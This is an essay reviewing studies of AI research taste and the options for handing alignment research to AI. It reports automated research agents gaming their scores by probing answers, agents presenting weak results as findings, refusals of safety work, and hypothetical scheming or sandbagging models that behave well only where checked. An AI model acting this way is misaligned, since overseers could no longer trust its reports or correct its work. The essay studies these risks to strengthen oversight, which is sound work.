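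Researchers also agreed more when the difference in quality seemed large. The benchmark therefore includes only pairs where one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Most pairs contain proposals written for different questions. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs with no clear preference to compare.

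The 77% agreement is for unusually clear cases. Four researchers comparing three proposals for each of 45 questions make 540 comparisons, and only 19 passed both filters. The figure also depends on four proposals that appear ten times each. Without them, agreement is about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts that models have to predict, and three researchers supplied 79.

Agreement can understate how accurate people are. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two researchers each find it with probability $a$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

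$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

On these assumptions, 53% agreement means each researcher is right about 62% of the time, 68% agreement means about 80%, and 77% agreement means about 87%. But researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree without being right. Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals, so it's unclear how often that happened.

### Causes of disagreement

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

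| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
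| Other causes | 19% |

The first four causes make up 37% of the disagreements, and all of them look open to local checks, though Baig and colleagues don't group them this way. Someone with little research taste could compare a reviewer's summary with the proposal, search for earlier papers, or ask the writer to explain a confusing sentence. Low-bandwidth oversight might handle much of this quite well.

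It's less certain that fixing these problems would make researchers agree. The discussions let them correct each other's misreadings, yet their revised verdicts as a whole agreed no better with the other pair's. Someone who misread a proposal might have disliked it anyway for a different reason.

Empirical expectations, which correspond to the probabilities $P(o\mid a)$ in the formula for a project's value, are harder to check. As with the lie detector, someone has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count.

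The disagreements about weights look at first like differences in values. In one, a researcher preferred a study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because she thought it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal, citing research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree.

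Few people want novelty for its own sake. Two researchers who both want safer AI may weigh novelty differently because one of them predicts that original projects will succeed more often. A team can therefore settle only some disagreements about weights by writing down its goals. It could also fix the weights in advance, as Dawes would recommend, but it would still need evidence that they were good.

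### How models did on TASTE

AI models can already write proposals that pass for human work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship, and nobody noticed that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

Models did worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Most scored close to 50%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, although it led the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which mostly measures how well models judge objections. Skill at judging objections may not help much with judging proposals, because a proposal's merit depends partly on how experiments will turn out, whereas a model can read both an objection and the position it attacks.

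The models scored low partly because they often ignored an instruction, also given to the researchers, to judge each proposal on its merits and not by how closely it answered the question. Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

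TASTE also provides a small test of Leike's suggestions that a written rubric could guide automated researchers and that models could learn taste from examples. The rubric was the one the researchers had used, and the examples included full proposals with researchers' scores, rankings and comments.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
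| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The rubric helped most models at least a little. Examples helped some and hurt others, and the models' written justifications suggest why. One model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who gives mostly 3s, marks down ideas that rely on synthetic data, and saves 4s for concrete security measurements. It then chose the proposal that fitted this profile. The profile may describe the researcher's habits fairly, but it leaves out whether the project would make AI safer. Baig and colleagues concluded that models were learning flawed shortcuts from the examples, and left examples out of the standard test.

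Baig and colleagues report the most interesting result for decomposition in an appendix. They asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' answers about importance closely tracked their own overall preferences but correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers about novelty had almost no relation to their own overall preferences but correlated more strongly with the researchers' (0.36 to 0.51).

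So the models could detect something the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight in their overall verdicts. Dawes described the same pattern in doctors, whose ratings of biopsies were useful but who combined those ratings badly. Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation, 0.51. If its novelty scores were roughly normally distributed, choosing the proposal it rated more novel would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for its overall verdicts. That estimate uses the best of several correlations, selected after the fact, and the pairs share many proposals, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Still, it suggests that applying a simple formula to a model's ratings might produce better judgments than asking the model for a verdict.

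Models look better on some other tests. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable. An average of two people is less noisy than one person, though. A third expert as good as the first two should have a correlation with their average of

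$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1+0.56)/2}}\approx 0.63$$

The AI judges were therefore a little worse than an expert, but the gap was much smaller than on TASTE. The nine systems may have differed enough in quality to make the task easier.

### Learning from citations and later papers

Learning from experts requires a lot of their time. Citations are free and plentiful, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train a model they call Scientific Judge. They define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive,

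$$I(p)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. In practice they used citation counts to date. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had far more citations. The model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and guessed which paper had more. Training rewarded it when it was right.

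The table gives results for the version with 30 billion parameters. An answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders. For the physics test, the researchers trained a separate copy on computer science papers alone.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, physics papers | 64.4% | 70.9% |
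| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher or papers on similar topics, so the model had learned something general about what research communities respond to, rather than just recognizing famous names and popular subjects. In one example, it correctly ranked a paper on an optimization method above one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimization methods stay in use longer.

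They describe this as scientific taste, citing Hume's idea that the shared verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. But popularity can be a poor guide to significance. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is a "sleeping beauty", a paper recognized only long after publication. For decades it would have counted as the worse paper in most pairs, and training would have taught the model to pass it over. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of delayed impact. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the standing of a paper's journal as its signal. That signal measures what editors accept, so it has a similar weakness.

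Popularity is also much easier to predict than the preferences in TASTE. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the citation test without special training. This may be because the pairs in that test were chosen to have large gaps in citations, and because models are trained on a lot of text about which papers became popular but very little about which safety proposals experienced researchers rejected.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Nobody tested the ideas by experiment, but three other AI models preferred them to the untrained version's ideas 81.5% of the time. Training with rewards from an untrained judge gave 73.0%, so learning from citations accounted for only part of the improvement.

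The IdeaTaste benchmark from Zhong and colleagues compares AI proposals with the papers a community went on to publish. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest by a wide margin. They gave the highest ratings to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched among the fewest. This doesn't contradict the finding that unmatched proposals were worse on average, but it would be a mistake to choose a model by its matching score.

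The agents in that study also matched the research community more closely on which problems to study, and why, than on how to study them. For example, one paper made a large model more efficient to run by retraining the component that selects which parts of the model to use. An AI proposal for the same problem would leave the model unchanged and add a system to predict which parts it would need. Reviewers' ratings are consistent with this difference. On a 100-point scale, AI proposals scored 4 points below human papers on presentation but 20 points below on expected success. Part of the difference between problems and methods is unavoidable, since even human papers share problems much more often than methods.

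### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers weigh the same merits differently, a model might do better by learning one person's taste. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this in quantum computing with a method that is partly a formula. An AI model scores each proposal on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The preference for proposal $A$ over proposal $B$ is then

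$$U=\sum_k w_k\,[s_k(A)-s_k(B)]+\sum_r \alpha_r\,[a_r(A)-a_r(B)]$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Each $a_r$ measures how strongly special rule $r$ applies to the proposal, and $\alpha_r$ is the rule's weight. The first sum is an ordinary weighted formula of the kind Meehl and Dawes studied. The second allows for exceptions, like the broken leg that keeps Meehl's professor away from the movies. A rule might discount a high novelty score when the proposal doesn't support its claim to be new.

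The "hindsight" in the title refers to how the system learns its scoring guide and rules. Fan and colleagues rewrote published work as proposals, without the results. A student model judged the proposals. A teacher model with access to later evidence, such as follow-up papers and citations, then reviewed the student's mistakes and revised the student's written instructions. A filter rejected revisions that revealed what happened later. The resulting instructions are readable by people and can be used on new proposals.

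The system then adapted to seven quantum researchers, each of whom compared 15 pairs of proposals. It scored 0.693 on ten further pairs per person. A score of 1 means that it predicted every choice correctly with the proposals shown in both orders, and pairs count for more when the researcher was confident. An AI model that was simply shown the 15 comparisons scored 0.479. This is consistent with the results on TASTE, where examples alone did not reliably teach taste.

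However, most of the success came before any personal adaptation. The general version scored 0.680. Adjusting the weights for each person gave 0.679, and adding personal rules raised the score to 0.693, a difference of about one of the 70 test pairs. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the rules captured more of these conflicts than the weights did. With so few people, this is only weak evidence against the view that taste is just a fixed set of weights.

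In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict two PhD researchers' taste without using any criteria. Each researcher rated 2,000 AI-written ideas by how much they liked them, and the team trained a separate model on each person's ratings. On new requests, the models ordered pairs of ideas the same way as their own researcher 76.6% and 80.0% of the time. Each model also matched the other researcher about 75% of the time, so the two people's tastes overlapped considerably. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the two researchers only 54% and 46% of the time. The ideas came from five AI models of very different ability, so the trained models may have partly learned to recognize ideas from the weaker ones.

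Learned taste is also easy to exploit. When Gu and colleagues trained another model to produce ideas that a taste model would score highly, they added penalties for unsupported claims, repetition of existing work, impractical plans, unimportant results and incoherence. In one version, the taste model imitated GPT-5.6 Terra, an AI model. They removed either the penalties or the learned taste from this version and asked Terra to compare the results with those of the complete version. Terra preferred the complete version in 69 of 76 comparisons when the penalties were missing, and in 51 of 76 when the learned taste was missing. The penalties therefore mattered more than the learned taste, even by Terra's own taste. Because Terra did all the judging, the result may not carry over to people.

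### Learning from experimental results

None of these methods can show that a judgment was correct, because the model learns what somebody liked or cited. Wen and colleagues used experimental results instead. They took 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, where both ideas in a pair had the same goal, and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which one had done better on more benchmarks. On 1,585 pairs that each included at least one more recent idea, a system combining the trained model with a search of earlier papers was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance.

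The system did not seem to rely on superficial clues. Its accuracy barely changed when the researchers attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, or when the older idea had won. On 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had tested, it got 63.6% right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports a similar result with smaller models, which matched or beat leading models after training on past outcomes.

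Writing out reasons made the predictions much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained only on which idea had won reached 77% accuracy, while versions trained to explain their reasoning first reached about 48%. The explanations came from GPT-4.1 itself, which had no real understanding of the task and scored about 51% without training, so many were probably bad explanations that happened to end in the right answer. Models that reason better might not have this problem. But with Wen and colleagues' system, an overseer who insisted on seeing the steps would have lost everything gained from training. The overseer could still check the system's record by comparing its predictions with the results.

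Results are not a perfect standard either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a vaccine project that researchers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Funding it may have been a good decision even though the project failed. Such bad luck should largely average out over thousands of pairs, but it makes any single result weak evidence about someone's taste.

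A more serious limitation is that this kind of training needs ideas that people have already compared on a benchmark. Those ideas come mostly from research that is easy to verify, where quick experiments can already substitute for taste. For research where taste matters most, the available training signals are expert agreement and popularity.

Researchers could try to fill the gap by carrying out the proposals in TASTE. Each is meant to take two people four months, so the benchmark's 50 proposals would take about 33 person-years. AI agents could probably do much of this work faster, but someone would have to decide what the results were worth. For example, if the study of monitoring systems found that past sessions help a model attack, a person would still have to judge whether a model with hidden aims would behave the same way.

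## What follows for handing alignment research to AI

Developers who want AI systems to do alignment research need some way to handle the judgments that nobody has managed to check in parts, such as whether a framing is confused. They have at least four options:

- Automate the work that experiments and proofs can settle, and use it to make the rest easier to check.
- Let AI systems do the work while people go on making the judgments of taste.
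- Train a model to have good taste, without breaking its judgments up, and rely on it where nobody can check.
- Let a person or a model judge in whatever way works best, and decompose only the checking.

A developer could combine these. The best choice for a particular judgment depends a lot on what happens when the judgment is wrong.

### What a mistake costs

A poor choice of problem mostly wastes effort, and AI reduces the money lost that way. Anthropic's nine copies of Claude did 800 hours of research for about $18,000. Suppose every project costs that much and one in 20 is worthwhile. Each success then costs $360,000 on average. A researcher with enough taste to double the success rate would halve that cost, but a developer could get as many successes without the researcher by paying for twice as many projects. Lost time is harder to replace than money if more capable models are about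 to arrive. Still, a team that finds no solution knows that it hasn't found one, and Bowkis and colleagues treat that failure separately from being wrongly confident of success.

A misjudged result can produce that wrong confidence. Suppose agents invent 1,000 methods for making models honest, and 50 of them work. A reviewer approves 80% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. The approved methods then include 40 that work and about 48 that don't, so more than half are useless. More research would increase both numbers but leave the proportion the same. The proportion could even get worse if agents were trained on the reviewer's approval, since they would learn what gets past the reviewer.

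A confused framing can waste effort and produce false confidence. A team might spend a year building lie detectors, then release a model because none of them flagged it, even though the model misleads people using only true statements. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to spread once agents invent their own measures of alignment, since a flaw in a measure affects every later study aimed at improving the score.

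Choosing problems can also be risky. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks that people supervise badly. If every team chooses to study lies, a safety assessment will report no problems with other kinds of deception, and a reader may take that as evidence that there are none.

### Starting with what experiments and proofs can settle

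Carlsmith proposes first building an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a term borrowed from Leike. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier. With its help, the remaining research would go far faster than people could do it alone.

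The order in which research is handed to AI depends on how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but physicists and biologists have a good record of answering them. Alignment researchers may have an advantage, because they can look inside an AI model more easily than a neuroscientist can examine a brain, and can run many experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this work, and more worried about conceptual research.

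The automated researchers would then study ways of checking conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether debate helps people find them. They could also test forecasts about society without waiting decades, by simulating a simple society and forecasting what happens in it.

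Carlsmith argues that people could build an AI that can do conceptual research without having done much of that research themselves. He answers the objection that this is circular by arguing that people wouldn't need to do much physics to build an AI physicist. He is cautiously optimistic that the kinds of experiments researchers already run could take them most of the way to an alignment MVP. Someone would still have to combine the results into a risk assessment, which is partly conceptual work.

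Recent studies support the first half of the plan. In the study that cost $18,000, people supplied the problem, the datasets and the score, and gave each copy of Claude a different, vague starting point. Anthropic reports that without the different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the human researchers had. The copies' best method, developed on chat data, also worked on mathematics and, less well, on code. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

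The copies also cheated. For example, they found correct answers by changing a single answer, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that none of them had predicted the tricks, and that the copies found new ones after each fix. They conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

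In the later study of ten kinds of misbehavior, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and their best method came from about 150 attempts. People had again chosen the benchmarks, and that choice mattered, because agents that tried to improve only one benchmark found no method that generalized.

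AI systems are also getting better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research tasks while the same AI coder ran everything. They compared how much computing time each needed to reach a given score:

$$M=\frac{\text{time the best expert needed}}{\text{time the model needed}}$$

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 therefore has an $M$ of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the figure for leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. On these tasks, the best AI showed better taste in experiments than the experts. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and gave every participant the problem and the score, so the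 result is little evidence of how well AI chooses problems or spots confused framings.

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

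The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They then dropped these ideas after testing them on small hand-built or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents had sensible ideas but misjudged what their evidence showed, which is more dangerous than having poor ideas.

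Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared, though newer models may do better.

The weak point in Carlsmith's plan is the step from research that people can check to research that they can't. Its tests use string theory results that have been held back and mistakes planted in arguments, so somebody already knows the right answers. A method could pass all of these tests and still fail on a question that confuses experts. Carlsmith accepts that it is unclear how far such methods will go, and doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were broken into parts and AI debaters helped them.

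A reader who replied to Carlsmith argued that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or chip production and try again after a failure, whereas alignment researchers must rely on fallible human judgment to decide whether they have succeeded and may not get a second attempt. If this makes capabilities research easier to automate, automating the work that can be checked first could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

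### Keeping people in charge of taste

The case for leaving taste to people rests largely on an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't get the client to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to AI will be in the client's position, and a better expert won't help them because they don't know what to ask for and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

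For example, someone might ask a simple language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague looks inside the model and confirms that it is only predicting the text that would probably come next. Their boss concludes that the answer must be reliable because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. But a prediction of what text usually follows such a question is no evidence about the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. He also points out that people in this position don't know they have failed, so they can't improve by trial and error.

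A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected that understanding a good idea is easier than having it. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and public argument in general would be useless. This is a fair reply to the claim that people can't outsource research they couldn't have done themselves, but a weaker one to the claim that they can't outsource research they can't evaluate, which the reviewer partly accepts. An AI could learn to explain its work well on topics people understand, but they would find it hard to tell whether its explanations were still reliable on topics they don't.

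Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment, especially the hard parts. He thinks even partial understanding helps, because a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake.

The obvious objection to relying on people is that they are slow, and the timings in TASTE show roughly how slow. Each proposal took four researchers about 10 minutes each, including the discussions that Baig and colleagues arranged. For 1,000 proposals, that comes to

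$$1000\times4\times10\text{ minutes}\approx 670\text{ hours}$$

This is about four months of full-time work for one person. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, it would cost about $100,000, or $100 per proposal. That is less than 1% of the cost of carrying out a proposal, if each one costs as much as Anthropic's $18,000 study.

The estimate is probably low. A commenter on the benchmark by Baig and colleagues doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An hour per researcher instead of 10 minutes would raise the total to 4,000 hours, about two years of work. The time also yields less information than the total suggests, because most of the researchers' verdicts agreed no better than chance.

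Judging finished research takes much longer than judging proposals. Kirgis and colleagues note that a thorough review takes an expert on the question several days. Reviewing 1,000 papers at two eight-hour days each would take one person about eight years. An overseer who is short of experts should therefore probably let AI systems choose more of the problems and save the experts' time for results and framings, where mistakes do more harm.

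In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still make most of the judgments that the safety assessment depends on, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment and whether a model has really improved or only learned to score well. Anthropic's two studies are still at this stage, but people may not stay in charge for long.

Later, agents propose new research programs, invent the measures of success and write more of the safety assessments. The assessments may at first resemble the ones people write, then come to rely on unfamiliar concepts. People still make the final decision, but may no longer understand what they are approving. They will also have more to read, and Bowkis and colleagues expect hurried reviewers to miss more mistakes. So requiring human approval of every result wouldn't by itself ensure that human taste guides the research.

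### Training taste whole

If people can't supply enough taste, developers could try to train it into a model and accept its verdicts without asking for steps. The main reason for optimism is that models already learn some judgments this way, including which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks. People can also often recognize the better decision once they know the results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents decisions from recorded tasks, each with two possible directions and a label for the better one. After reading summaries of what had followed, human reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference. This doesn't show that anyone could have recognized the better decision beforehand, which is what taste requires.

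The difficulty is generalizing from judgments with known outcomes to judgments without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably score such designs, so the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem close, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model has learned to predict something else.

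Some people hope that general skill will carry over to fuzzy tasks, since models trained mostly on checkable tasks have also become good at writing. Bowkis and colleagues think this example is misleading because people are good at judging writing, so developers could train models directly on human opinions of it. Developers can't do the same for tasks where human opinion is systematically wrong.

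Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 can handle level 3. This evidence seems most convincing when the levels differ only in difficulty. A model's record in choosing experiments is weaker evidence that it can spot confused framings, because that may be a different skill.

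Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to confirm that a skill has carried over to a hard task. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict it, or they could find a better way to evaluate the task itself, perhaps by decomposing it. So even if developers train taste as a whole, they may still need decomposition to find out whether the training worked.

### When trusting an AI's taste assumes that it is aligned

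A model can have excellent taste and still deliberately give bad advice. Carlsmith compares the problem to a detective who hears a long, consistent alibi and believes it partly because the suspect seems unable to invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. How strongly an answer counts as evidence depends on what the listener already knows about the person or system giving it.

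Some uses of an AI's taste require hardly any trust in its motives. If a model suggests a way to prove a theorem and a proof checker accepts the resulting proof, the model's reasons don't matter. If a model with bad intentions recommends an experiment that people can check thoroughly, it would mostly just waste their time, although it could still steer them away from experiments that might expose it.

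Suppose a model decides whether the evidence shows that its successor is safe, or whether everyone has been asking the wrong question. If people can't check the verdict, they have to rely on the model's good behavior elsewhere. But a scheming model could behave well only where people can check it, so its record would be no evidence that its verdict is sound. Trusting the model's research taste therefore assumes much of what the research was supposed to establish.

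Using AI for alignment research is less circular than it looks, because the model doesn't have to be aligned in every respect. It only has to make an honest effort at the research, and people might be able to confirm that even if they can't judge the research itself. Carlsmith hopes that better tools for reading a model's internal reasoning could reveal whether it is trying to mislead people. The staged plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyze also requires people to confirm that the first research agent isn't scheming, and if they get that wrong, every later assessment may be wrong too.

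The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. An overseer can see a refusal and give the task to someone else. A model that quietly did worse work would be a more serious problem for anyone relying on its taste, because a promising direction might look like a dead end.

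### Decomposing only the checking

An overseer could also let people and models form judgments however they like, then divide up the work of checking the results. Number theorists already benefit from this when a computer checks a proof that no human fully understands. Experimental research has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, but parts of it are easy to check separately. Somebody can rerun the code, compare the write-up with the records, or search for earlier work.

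Chen and colleagues built several such checks into their study. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, and could not change the paper after seeing the results. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. The agents never saw the final benchmark. None of this requires knowing how the agent thought of the method, and together the checks rule out many ways of getting a good score dishonestly.

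Most AI research systems are harder to check than they need to be. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what the developers of 24 systems had made public. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or run records that others would need to reproduce a result for only 38%. They had reported a method of checking whether an idea was new for 38% as well. Developers could fix much of this without any progress on research taste.

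The two rejected papers show that checking is useful but limited. The agents in that study sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have redesigned their research or started again. An overseer who had read the reviews would have known not to trust the papers, so checking can help prevent false confidence. But it didn't produce a good paper, because that also required the taste to see what to do instead.

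Wentworth's argument also applies to checking the work, because a client who doesn't know what to ask for won't know what to check. Anthropic's researchers, though experts, failed to predict how their agents would cheat. They caught the tricks they know about by inspecting the work, and nobody can say how many they would have missed on a problem they understood less well. Checking each paper separately also misses assumptions that many papers share.

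Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how many errors the checks miss. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI help to look for them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can calculate what share the second team found. The figure would probably be too optimistic for confused framings, since nobody can plant a confusion they haven't recognized.

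They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons, so that experts have time to check those studies carefully. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. But if the original research rested on a confused framing, studies that repeated the confusion could get a perfect score.
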